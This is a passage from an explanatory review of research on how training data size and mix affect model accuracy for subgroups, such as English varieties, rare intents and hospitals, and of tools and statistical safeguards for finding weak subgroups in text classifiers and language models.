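Here γ is the ratio of the two values of α, and Δβ is the comparison group's β minus the group's own. If the group starts with the higher loss, the relative gap narrows when Δβ is negative and widens when it is positive. For example, if Δβ is 0.004, each tenfold increase in compute raises the ratio by about 0.9%. The formula has no error floor, so it would eventually predict ratios that approach zero or grow without limit, and it can only describe a trend over a certain range.

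On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, the gaps between subjects narrowed even though nobody had raised the share of texts about law or philosophy, which MMLU counts among the humanities. With one text collection, the loss fell from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions and from 2.45 to 1.56 on STEM questions. The humanities came within 5% of STEM with a second collection and remained 12% behind with the third.

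Regional varieties of English did not all follow this pattern. Held and colleagues measured loss on written texts from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words per variety and uses the same sampling plan in each country. Loss fell for every variety, but at different rates. The table shows how each variety's loss changed relative to US English for each tenfold increase in compute, with the range over the three text collections.

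| Variety | Relative change per tenfold compute | Gap to US English |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | +0.3% to +0.5% | Narrows |
| Singapore | 0% to +0.1% | Roughly constant |
| Nigeria | −0.3% to −0.8% | Widens |
| Sri Lanka | −0.5% to −0.9% | Widens |

These slopes are small. At 0.9% per tenfold increase in compute, a millionfold increase would raise the ratio of the losses by about 5.5%. But they can change which group the models do worst on. With one of the collections, models did worse on Singaporean than on Nigerian English until compute reached 6 × 10^19 operations, where the order reversed.

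Across ten varieties of English, the slopes were better for countries that had more English speakers online when researchers compiled the corpus (correlation 0.82 to 0.84). Ten times as many speakers went with a slope 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points better. This fits the idea that groups with more text in the training data gain more from larger models. But the number of speakers online is only a rough measure of the amount of text, and ten countries are too few to rule out other explanations, such as similarity to US English, which is greater for Canadian English than for Nigerian English.

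Held and colleagues also varied data and model size separately. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more and more text, the loss fell for all varieties together, and their positions relative to US English hardly changed. When they enlarged the model but kept the amount of text constant, the gaps shifted much as they had when both grew. This is the most direct evidence from language models that more text of the same kind leaves a gap in place. But the model trained on more text was tiny, and a larger one might make better use of the extra text.

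All these results concern loss, not the accuracy of answers. Held and colleagues found that loss predicts accuracy well on MMLU, but for regional English they measured only how well the models predict existing texts. They acknowledge that researchers know little about how this relates to usefulness. Nigerian and American texts also mention different people and places, so part of the difference in loss may come from content rather than the variety of English.

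The largest models in the experiment were trained with 10^20 operations, far fewer than today's leading models, and had none of the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Yang found a dialect gap in GPT-5.5, a much larger model, but results for a single model can't show whether the gap grows or shrinks with scale.

### Disagreement about what counts as better

Learning curves compare groups by a single measure, such as loss or accuracy, but Diaz and Madaio (2023) argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that groups may disagree about what makes a model good. A developer could judge predictive text by how quickly people finish writing, how much they edit or how many suggestions they accept. The best measure may differ between someone texting a friend and someone writing a scientific paper. Ideas of fairness vary too. Diaz and Madaio cite research from India, where caste and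 religion matter in ways that measures based on US discrimination law don't capture.

Some researchers argue that a measure of quality reflects the people whose data the developer uses for evaluation. As the dataset grows, it includes more groups, some of which will have incompatible standards, so the measure is more likely to be wrong for somebody.

That conclusion is only partly convincing. A larger sample from the same population contains more groups, but those groups and their disagreements existed before anyone sampled them. The risk increases more clearly when a product reaches new communities, which Diaz and Madaio also discuss. They present no experiment in which more data makes a model better by one group's standard and worse by another's. They do cite research on image models that became more likely to label Black people's faces as criminals as the training set grew. This failure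 is serious, but an ordinary test for wrong labels would detect it, so it isn't evidence of conflicting standards.

Their objection affects how to interpret the results for regional English. Some Nigerian users might want a chatbot to reply in Nigerian English, while others might want it to understand Nigerian English but reply in a more international style. A lower loss on Nigerian texts would not show whether the chatbot does what either group wants. More text can't settle which style to aim for, so the developers would have to ask the users.

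## When added data hurts a subgroup or does nothing for it

In the discussion so far, the new data have had the same mix as the old. But the mix often changes as a dataset grows, because developers add features to a product, take in records from another source or collect more examples from one group. Some of these changes lower a subgroup's accuracy, and others do not affect it.

### A new command in a growing dataset

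Digital assistants sort each request into an intent, such as playing the radio or checking email. To add an intent, developers write some examples of it and retrain the model on all their data. In *When More Data Hurts*, Stengel-Eskin, Platanios and colleagues (2022) simulated what happens to such an intent as the rest of the dataset grows. For each of five intents, they kept the number of training examples at 30 and increased the full training set from 750 to 18,000 examples, so the intent's share fell from 4% to less than 0.2%. They used a classifier based on BERT.

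Average accuracy rose steadily, while accuracy on the new intent usually fell.

In a second test, the model had to turn each request into a short program. "Make a meeting with my boss", for example, requires a function called FindManager. The new function always had 100 examples, while the total grew from 5,000 to almost 120,000. Accuracy on the new function often went up and down instead of falling steadily, as it did for FindManager. The researchers suggest that two effects compete. Adding programs of any kind helps the model write valid ones, but it also reduces the new function's share of the data and weakens the link between that function and the words that indicate it.

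They call this weakening source signal dilution. For a set of cue words, they define

signal strength = (training examples that contain a cue word and need the function) / (all training examples that contain a cue word)

For FindManager, the cue words are "boss", "manager" and "supervisor". With 5,000 training examples, the signal strength was 1.0, meaning that every request with one of these words needed the function. With 100,000, it was 0.6, because some requests with these words, such as "Add my manager's wife", needed a different function.

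Only 100 examples require FindManager, so at most 67 competing examples are enough to lower the strength to 0.6. If the function's examples had grown in proportion to the dataset, there would have been 2,000 of them, and the strength would still be about 0.97. Dilution on this scale happens because the subgroup's data stay fixed while the rest of the dataset grows, so random sampling that keeps the subgroup's share constant wouldn't produce it.

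The researchers chose the cue words by hand from those that best predicted each intent or function in the smallest dataset. Words picked this way tend to look less reliable in a larger sample, so falling signal strength is only weak evidence about why accuracy fell. The researchers got better evidence by changing the training data.

### Copying rare examples and removing competing ones

One simple remedy is to copy the new intent's examples. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tried making 32 copies of each and, separately, enough copies to keep the intent's share at 4%. Copying often slowed the decline but usually didn't stop it. In a few cases, such as questions about email, 32 copies made accuracy rise steadily.

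Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, often raised accuracy on the new intent or function, but in some cases it did worse than ordinary training at many dataset sizes. Accuracy still generally fell as the dataset grew.

The researchers then replaced the competing examples with ones without any of the cue words. The new intent was still just as rare, but the decline often shrank, and accuracy on several intents and functions rose with more data. Rarity alone therefore can't explain the original decline.

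Removing these examples lowered accuracy, sometimes substantially, on test requests that contained a cue word but belonged to another intent. A model that was not trained on "Add my manager's wife" is likely to treat it as a question about someone's manager.

For the original result, the researchers measured accuracy only on requests that belonged to the new intent. A model can score well on these by choosing that intent whenever it sees a cue word, even though this mislabels some other requests. Part of the decline may therefore come from the model learning to rely less on cue words. Counting false matches as well would show whether users were worse off overall.

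Dilution is probably not the whole explanation either. With 32 copies of each FindManager example, the model would see 3,200 examples against at most 67 competing ones, which would bring the signal strength back to about 0.98. If only signal strength mattered, copying should have worked about as well as removal. But copies add no new wording, and a model can memorize 100 sentences without learning to recognize others like them.

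### Tests on newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated this experiment on recent language models. In the closest study, *English is Not All You Need* (2026), Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues trained five Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on math problems and on API calling, which means turning a request into a command for another program. They increased the number of languages in the training data to as many as ten while keeping the number of examples per language constant, at 10,000 for math.

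Adding a second language to English-only training data raised accuracy in English by a median of 3.4 points on math and 0.9 points on API calling. It helped in 75% of the comparisons (95% interval, 60% to 86%). As the researchers added more languages, accuracy mostly kept rising in languages with little available text, such as Bengali and Swahili, and leveled off in the others. Only the smallest model got slightly worse, on API calling.

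A subgroup can therefore make up a smaller share of the training data without being hurt. But the added examples here were translations of the same problems, so they trained the same skill, and Japanese words seldom interfere with Bengali ones. In the intent experiment, the added examples used the subgroup's words for other purposes.

A drop in a subgroup's share of the training data can do more harm when the model has too little capacity to learn everything in that data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested whether models could complete facts such as a person's birthplace. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% or less of its training text. At 40%, it got 80% of the facts right.

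Longer training barely helped when biographies made up a small share of the training data. At a share of 20%, a model with 70 million parameters was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still memorized almost none. Gu and colleagues explain that training uses a model's limited capacity where it lowers the average loss most, and when the share of biographies is below a certain level, learning the web text always lowers it more. Larger models can learn from smaller shares. Leaving out some of the biographies also helped, because each remaining one then appeared more often in training.

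In this experiment, a larger share meant more repetition of the same biographies, which was enough for the model to memorize them. Copying may have been less effective for intents because recognizing a new way to ask for the radio requires varied examples, while memorizing a birthplace requires only repetition. The exact thresholds don't apply to large commercial models, which have far more capacity, or to dialects, which share most of their vocabulary and grammar with the rest of the training text.

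Two studies of multilingual pretraining also point to limited capacity, and the second also points to data quality. *ATLAS* (2025) finds that adding languages causes a mild loss because capacity is limited, though transfer between languages partly offsets it. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) keeps the total amount of text constant and finds that sampling very scarce languages more heavily brings in noisy text, which hurts performance. Raising a group's share of the data can therefore backfire when little good text is available for that group.

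### Data from a new source

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) examines what happens when developers who have used up their own data add someone else's. A larger training set usually helps, but records from another place may follow different patterns.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to predict people's income level from US census data. They first used data on 4,000 people from South Dakota, then added 12,000 from California. With logistic regression, a simple statistical model, accuracy on South Dakotans fell by 2.5 points, and accuracy on the racial group with the worst results fell by 3.5 points. Three of the other four types of model also got worse. Yet logistic regression's accuracy on a test set drawn from both states rose from 76.8% to 78.4%.

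One possible reason is that the same job pays more in California, so a model trained mostly on Californians would overestimate incomes in South Dakota. More Californian data would only reinforce the wrong pattern.

When the researchers instead kept the training set three quarters Californian as they enlarged it, accuracy on South Dakotans rose steadily. But every increase also added South Dakotans, and accuracy never reached the best level from the first experiment, so this doesn't make a constant mixture the better choice.

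In the main experiments, models predicted which intensive care patients would die. Each of the 12 hospitals supplied 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients. Adding records from hospital 443 raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

To choose in advance which hospitals' data to add, Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the records of two hospitals apart, and used how easily it did so as a measure of how much the hospitals differed. For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the area under the curve from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. But the measure is a rough guide, because its correlation with how well a model trained at one hospital worked at another was −0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation. Differences in the patients' age, sex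 and race were not significant predictors.

The effect on racial groups was even less predictable. The next table shows what happened when the researchers added the three most similar hospitals.

| Test hospital | Worst-group accuracy | Gap between best and worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 443 | 58.3% → 83.3% | 32.9 → 5.0 points |
| 199 | 75.0% → 50.0% | 19.8 → 44.8 points |

These large changes in accuracy probably rest on very few patients. The accuracies for hospital 443 would result from 7 and then 10 correct predictions for 12 patients, and those for hospital 199 from 3 and then 2 correct predictions for 4 patients. The groups may have been that small, and the researchers suggest small samples as the likely reason for the result at hospital 199. The table can't show whether the added data helped or harmed anyone.

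Rolf and colleagues found a clearer case in a collection of skin photographs from several medical studies. One study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving those images out raised the area under the curve on images from the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, although the training set shrank by 44%. The formula they used to plan data collection would not predict this, because it assumes that adding data from any group never hurts performance.

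### Raising the subgroup's own share

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tested whether adding data from the subgroup itself helps. They varied a subgroup's share of the training data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, keeping the total number of examples fixed. They used chest X-rays, skin photographs and the CivilComments collection of toxic and harmless comments.

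For the comments, they first trained BERT on a random sample, then trained it further with different allocations, adjusting either the whole network or only its last layer. The table shows how much accuracy on a subgroup rose as its allocation went from 0% to 100%, estimated with a fitted straight line. Each figure averages the two subgroups that the property creates, such as comments that mention religion and comments that don't. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, which gives toxic and harmless comments equal weight.

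| Property that divides the comments | Whole network | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions sexual orientation | 9.4 points | 0.0 |
| Mentions race | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Mentions religion | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| Mentions gender | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Written before or after 2017 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Random division | 0.8 | −0.1 |

A random division shouldn't matter, so its 0.8 points show roughly how large chance effects are. The effect of the year is only a little larger. Sexual orientation clearly matters when the whole network changes, but none of the properties matters much when only the last layer changes. In the chest X-rays, the patients' race, insurance and marital status made almost no difference even when the whole network changed.

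Even at an allocation of 0%, BERT had probably already seen around 540 comments from the subgroup, because the random sample for the first round contained 17,920 comments and about 3% of all comments mention sexual orientation. The results therefore show the effect of additional data from the subgroup. When Alloula and colleagues trained models in a single round, the effects on loss were about ten times as large as with last-layer training.

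This helps explain why Rolf and colleagues found that allocation mattered more. They varied it in the same way on five datasets, but without a first round on a random sample of the same data. Each group's loss generally fell as its allocation rose. The overall loss hardly changed over the middle range, but in the image datasets it rose sharply when one group was nearly absent. In the photographs of animals and vehicles, for instance, it rose steeply once animals or vehicles made up less than about a tenth or a fifth of the training set.

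Giving rare groups more weight, including with Group DRO, also helped most when a group was nearly absent. It helped less than starting with a good allocation, and for the book reviews it increased the loss.

### The latent separation hypothesis

Alloula and colleagues wanted to predict which subgroups would benefit from a larger share of the training data. Their latent separation hypothesis is that a subgroup's share matters when its representations, the lists of numbers that reach the pretrained network's last layer, differ from those of other examples with the same label. If harmless comments have similar representations whether or not they mention religion, the last layer can learn the same thing from either kind. If the representations differ, the last layer needs examples of both kinds.

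They measure the difference with the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose that, for each label, the distance between the two subgroups' representations is at most ε. Two classifiers use these representations and differ only in their last layers, which come from training on different allocations. The researchers prove that

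|A₁(g) − A₂(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A₁ − A₂|

where A₁(g) and A₂(g) are the two classifiers' balanced accuracies on subgroup g, and A₁ and A₂ are their balanced accuracies overall. If ε is 0.05 and the overall accuracies differ by 1 point, changing the allocation can change accuracy on the subgroup by at most 11 points.

The theorem limits the effect of allocation when representations are similar, but it doesn't guarantee any effect when they differ. The limit is also loose. It ranged up to about 25 points for most subgroups of comments and X-rays, while the actual changes from last-layer training on comments were less than half a point. The proof assumes fixed representations, so it doesn't cover training the whole network, where allocation made the most difference.

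Another problem is that a low measured distance is not enough to apply the theorem. The theorem concerns the whole list of numbers in a representation, but Alloula and colleagues compare one number at a time and average the results. For example, a representation might have just two numbers, each either 0 or 1, that always match in one subgroup and always differ in the other. If 0 and 1 are equally common in each position within both subgroups, the averaged distance is zero, even though the subgroups never have the same representation.

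The support for the wider hypothesis is mainly empirical. The measured distance correlated with sensitivity to allocation in all three datasets, including when the researchers trained the whole network. They argue that the usual explanations, such as a subgroup's rarity or the model's initial accuracy on it, don't predict sensitivity consistently. That is true across the datasets, but for the comments, sensitivity correlated strongly with two of these factors, at 0.93 with the model's initial accuracy on a subgroup and −0.95 with the measure of its imbalance between toxic and harmless comments. The text experiment therefore doesn't show whether latent separation or one of these factors explains the sensitivity.

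To test for a causal effect, the researchers trained a model on X-rays to represent the subgroups more similarly. The measured distance between subgroups fell by 13%, and the effect of allocation on accuracy fell from 1 point to zero. But overall accuracy also fell, from 79.4% to 73.7%. The model may have become less sensitive to allocation because it had lost useful information, so this is only preliminary evidence.

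### Balancing that breaks a shortcut

Other researchers have found large benefits from balancing groups. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), weighting the groups equally raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 61.3% to 72.0%. Discarding comments until all groups were the same size worked about as well, at 71.8%, even though it left only about a fifth of the training data.

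The difference lies in what they balanced. Idrissi and colleagues divided the comments into four groups by whether they were toxic and whether they mentioned any of eight identities. In the original data, 16.4% of comments that mentioned an identity were toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others, so a model could use the mention as a shortcut for predicting toxicity. When the four groups are equal in size, half of the comments are toxic whether or not they mention an identity, and the shortcut no longer works. Alloula and colleagues changed the share of comments that mentioned an identity but not the share of those that were toxic.

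Balancing only the toxic and harmless labels was less reliable. Weighting the two labels equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 67.5%, but discarding harmless comments until the labels were equally common lowered it to 51.2%. On MultiNLI, balancing again made little difference.

Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, explain why discarding data can help linear classifiers when extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples, which can push the boundary between the classes toward the smaller group. Making the groups equal in size corrects this imbalance. Discarding can also work better than reweighting because large networks tend to memorize rare examples, as Sagawa and colleagues described.

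### Telling the cases apart

If a subgroup does worse or no better after a developer adds data, the developer can look for the reason by retraining the model with one change at a time.

| Change to the training data | Likely explanation if the subgroup improves |
|---|---|
| Replace new examples that contain the subgroup's cue words but have other labels | The new data diluted its cues |
| Leave out one source | That source follows patterns that don't fit the subgroup |
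| Copy the subgroup's existing examples | Its share was too small |
| Replace general examples with new ones from the subgroup | It needs more varied examples of its own |
| Balance combinations of the label and a suspected shortcut | The model relied on the shortcut |

The developer should keep the total number of examples the same where possible, so that size doesn't affect the comparison. When leaving out a source, the developer can replace it with data from the others, if there is enough. Each version should be trained several times, because small differences can come from chance. The developer should also test examples that a change might harm, such as requests that contain "manager" but aren't about finding one.

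If removing competing examples raises accuracy, those examples were causing the errors, but removing them may not be the right remedy because users will still send similar requests. Adding more varied examples of both meanings would probably be better. If none of the changes helps, the errors may come from wrong labels, missing information or a model that is too simple.

All these comparisons require a subgroup test set large enough to detect a difference, so the developer has to know which subgroup to test.

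## Finding subgroups nobody has named

One way to look for an unknown weak subgroup is to list what a model should be able to do and write short tests for each ability.

### Checklists of abilities

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) turned this into a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter, such as the city in a complaint about an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a predictable effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make its rating more positive. Invariance and directional tests need no labels, so testers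 can run them on any collection of texts.

Templates turn one idea into many sentences. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a noun produces "I didn't love the food" and every other combination of the words on the tester's lists.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on three commercial sentiment classifiers and two research models, BERT (92.7% accuracy on a standard test) and RoBERTa (94.8%). The table gives the share of sentences on which each failed.

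| Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% | 18.8% | 11.0% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8% | 90.8% | 81.6% | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| "This aircraft is not private." | 40.4% | 39.6% | 74.2% | 98.4% | 95.4% |

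The last row is not a fair test of BERT and RoBERTa, because they were trained with only the labels "positive" and "negative". The researchers counted an answer as neutral when the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The other rows show real weaknesses, but a failure rate on a template doesn't measure how often people write such sentences.

In a user study, practitioners who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. The CheckList users still had to think of each weakness themselves.

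### Tests proposed by a language model

*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) gave part of that work to GPT-3. In its tool, AdaTest, the tester starts with a few tests on a topic. GPT-3 reads about seven of them and writes 25 to 150 similar ones. The tool runs these through the target model and lists the most likely failures first. The tester checks the first few, throws out invalid ones and keeps the rest as examples for the next round.

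Each round can bring the tests closer to a failure. One tester began with "This is not good", which a sentiment classifier gave no chance of being positive. A few rounds later, the classifier gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a 94% chance of being positive.

Ten experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Many were in topics where the same classifier had failed only 4% and 0% of the earlier template tests. The classifier rated "I really liked this place" as positive but "I really like this place" as neutral. A low failure rate on a template therefore doesn't rule out a weakness in the topic.

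Ribeiro and Lundberg also asked 24 people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative, to find harmless political comments that a toxicity classifier would flag. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with a simpler tool. But everyone used the simpler tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Testers wrote some comments for their own side and others while role-playing the other side. Additional raters were twice as likely to say they might post a comment themselves when testers wrote for their own side than when they role-played. People who belong to a group seem better at finding failures that matter to it.

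A later version of the tool, in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), displays the topics as a tree and lets testers mark an answer as "not sure". In one example, a sentiment model wrongly treats sanitation jobs as negative in four of six sentences. That is a good reason to investigate, but six sentences from a search for failures can't show how common the error is. *AdaT²* (2026) generates tests for airline, retail, telecom and banking chatbots that have to follow a company's rules. It counts how many of the limits in those rules the tests cover, and which sides of each limit. A rule that allows refunds within 24 hours, for instance, needs one case just inside the limit and another just outside it.

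### Clustering the worst errors

Developers who have labeled data can start from the model's errors on it instead of imagining weaknesses. *SEAL* (Rajani, Liang and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers. It takes the 1% or 2% of evaluation examples with the highest loss and clusters them by their representations in the classifier's last hidden layer. GPT-3 then gives each cluster a short name based on its examples. GPT-3 often gave larger clusters names as vague as "movie reviews", so the tool splits clusters until each has fewer than 25 examples.

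Rajani and colleagues then measured accuracy on all evaluation examples that fit each group's name, including those with a low loss. The table shows results for a sentiment model with 95% accuracy on Yelp reviews. The error counts were calculated from the published accuracies.

| Group | Reviews | Accuracy | Errors | Errors expected at the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clubs | 574 | 90% | 57 | 29 |
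| Cinemas | 231 | 85% | 35 | 12 |
| Dentists | 69 | 88% | 8 | 3 |
| Frozen custard | 37 | 83% | 6 | 2 |
| Waterfront businesses | 11 | 72% | 3 | 1 |

The waterfront group has the lowest accuracy, but this is based on three errors, which may be the same reviews that led the tool to the group. The larger groups have a milder form of this problem. If 24 of the 35 errors on cinema reviews were in the cluster that GPT-3 named, the other 207 cinema reviews would have an error rate of about 5%, no worse than average. This calculation is too harsh because it removes errors and keeps every correct answer, but only new reviews could show how large the gap is.

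A topic may also not be the cause of the errors. In a case study with the same model, the user found a cluster of reviews by customers who expected a bad experience but had a good one. Such reviews can be about clubs, dentists or anything else. If they are simply more common for some businesses, collecting more reviews of those businesses would be an inefficient way to fix the errors.

Some clusters reflected wrong labels rather than a weakness in the model. Groups with names like "trashy movies" and "terrible food" contained reviews labeled as positive, and Rajani and colleagues found that in many of these groups the model was right and the labels were wrong. The tool can also miss weak groups. When 5% of the answers are wrong, the 2% with the highest loss are the errors the model made most confidently, so a group with many less confident errors may not appear.

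In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) measured how many weak groups clustering misses by creating some on purpose. They trained image classifiers with wrong labels for certain groups, such as images showing elephants with people, and ran four clustering methods on the results. With artificial images of simple shapes, the methods found 43% to 88% of the weak groups. With photographs they found only 9% to 48%, even though the researchers had relaxed the criteria for counting a group as found. The methods did worse when a model had several weak groups, which they often merged, and most did worse on more narrowly defined groups. In the artificial images, the classifiers got nearly everything in the weak groups wrong, so a group of texts with 85% accuracy is probably harder to find.

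(He and colleagues also cluster examples, but they choose clusters by how the model responds to new data for them.)

### Choosing which examples to check

A cluster, or even a single error, may suggest a wider pattern. GPT-5 wrongly answered that Montreal is farther north than London and that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south. Perhaps it associates cold places with the north. To test this, a developer needs many more examples of the same kind, and finding them by hand in a whole dataset is slow.

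The cities come from *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, November 2025). The method starts with a few examples that an annotator has marked as inside or outside the group. A small classifier learns to predict membership from a language model's internal representations. The annotator then labels the examples the classifier is least certain about, and the classifier trains again with the new labels.

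Zhang and colleagues tried this on online comments from a toxicity dataset. For several groups, 2% to 10% of the membership labels were enough to identify members about as accurately as the full set did. Groups based on identity, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels, probably because the comments in each group share vocabulary. Groups based on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were harder to identify. For "disagree", the best result was 85.8% accuracy, from a neural network that used 250 of the 12,504 labels and needed careful tuning. A simpler classifier reached 83.0% with 1,000 labels.

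These percentages measure how well the method recognizes members of the group, not whether a toxicity classifier does badly on them. They are also hard to judge without knowing the group's size. If a fifth of all comments belonged to it, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate. The groups had names and labels before the experiment, so the results show that developers can find more members of a known group with little effort. To find an unknown group, someone would still have to notice the pattern in the first few errors.

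### Comparing two models word by word

Most of these methods require answers that are right or wrong, but a story or conversation can continue in many acceptable ways. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) therefore compares two language models by the probability each gives to the words of existing texts. Its data contained about 80 million words from web pages, books, code and academic papers.

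The tool represents each word by 768 numbers that describe its context, followed by the two models' probabilities for the word. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild all these numbers for each word from an average of about 50 out of 3,000 features. For each feature, the tool collects up to 50 words that show it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the median difference between the two probabilities is above 0.1, or if one model typically gives the words more than 2.7 times the probability the other does. Another language model names each group of words, and the researchers correct or reject bad names.

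The groups can be very specific, such as "were" in "if you were". The larger of two Llama 2 models did better on vernacular and unusual spellings. The chat version of the smaller model was much worse overall than the original at predicting text, but it did better on 17 of the 26 features that distinguished the two. Many of these involved narrative style and common phrases.

A lower probability isn't necessarily a mistake, so Tjuatja and Neubig checked whether some of the differences also appeared in text the models wrote. They chose eight characters or strings, such as tabs and commas, and counted them in 500 texts from each of two models. Six were significantly more common in the output of the model that the tool had predicted would use them more. Only three would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests.

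The comparison can't reveal a group that both models handle equally badly. This is a serious limitation because models often share weaknesses, as Uppadhyay and colleagues found for languages.

### Searching with new questions

A subgroup may also be missing from the available data. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) describes a tool that writes new questions and looks for patterns in the ones a model gets wrong.

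It starts with questions from a benchmark. A language model then writes a new question, either on a different topic or as a variation on an earlier one, and uses web search and computer code to find the correct answer. The target model answers the question, and another model checks the result. To decide which earlier question v to build on, the tool computes

score(v) = p(v) + β × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

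Here p(v) is the share of failures among the questions built on v, and N(v) is the number of those questions. N(u) is the same count for u, the question v came from, and β is a setting. The first term favors questions that have often led to failures, and the second favors those the search has rarely tried.

The tool then writes a short description of each error and clusters the failures by both question and error, because clustering by question alone would mostly group them by topic. To name a pattern, a language model reads typical failures from the cluster and some at its edge, each paired with a similar question that the target model got right. These pairs help prevent the description from being too broad. One cluster for GPT-5.2 concerned a specialized topic in spectroscopy. For the five models with published figures, 32% to 51% of the cases didn't fit into any cluster.

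The tool also reports an error rate, which is easy to misread. The next table shows the average error rate over four benchmarks for each model that wrote the questions.

| Target model | Questions by Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

The same Gemini model's error rate rises from 31% to 56%. Huang and colleagues write that the differences between target models stay consistent, but Gemini matched GPT-5.2 on one set of questions and was 10 points worse on the other.

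Some of the failures may be correct answers that were marked wrong. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of the tool's reference answers to be correct. If a model answered the other 6.4% of questions correctly but was marked wrong on all of them, they would account for a fifth of a measured 32% error rate.

Even with perfect reference answers, the figure wouldn't be the error rate that users experience, because the search is designed to ask more questions where it has found failures. Suppose that 10% of users' questions involve converting units, and that a model gets 30% of these wrong but only 2% of the others. Its error rate in use is 4.8%. If 80% of the questions in a search involve unit conversion, the search would report 24.4%. Its figure for unit conversion alone would also be wrong, since variations on failed questions are probably harder than the ones people usually ask. To measure the error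 rate on unit conversion, developers have to draw a random sample of real questions about it and check the answers.

### Weak groups that appear by chance

Any method that examines many groups will find some that look bad by chance. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, for data with recorded attributes, where a program can try every attribute and many combinations. Such a search may run thousands of tests. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, even eight independent tests have a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one.

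Their program, Slice Finder, starts with a budget for false alarms. It spends some of the budget on each test and earns some back whenever it finds a significant gap. It also requires a minimum effect size,

effect size = √2 × (loss on the group − loss on the rest) / √(σ²_group + σ²_rest)

where σ² is the variance of the loss. This expresses the gap in standard deviations, so that a very large group doesn't qualify because of a tiny but statistically significant gap. In a model that predicted incomes, people with doctorates had an average loss of 0.56, compared with 0.35 for everyone. The effect size was 0.33, between the usual values for a small effect (0.2) and a medium one (0.5).

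A simpler safeguard is to test the suspected groups again on new examples. In a hypothetical case, a search examines 1,000 groups of 100 examples each. The true error rate is 5% in 980 of the groups and 15% in the other 20. The developer keeps every group with at least 10 errors, then tests each one again on 100 new examples from that group.

| | Groups with a true rate of 5% | Groups with a true rate of 15% |
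|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 980 | 20 |
| At least 10 errors in the first test | about 28 | about 19 |
| At least 10 errors again in fresh examples | about 1 | about 18 |

After the first test, more than half of the suspected groups are false alarms. The second test removes nearly all of the false alarms but only one of the truly weak groups.

This works only if the developer defines each group in writing before looking at the new results and selects the fresh examples by that definition alone. Changing "cinema reviews" to "cinema reviews that mention popcorn" after seeing the new errors would start another search. Developers can set aside part of their data for the second test, as Bissoto and colleagues did with X-rays, but a rare group may then have too few examples in each part.

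### Whether people interpret the groups correctly

A clustering method may return a group without a reliable name, so someone has to look at the examples and say what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or broccoli. Two clustering methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, produced some of the groups, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected other photographs that fit each description and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general.

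| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

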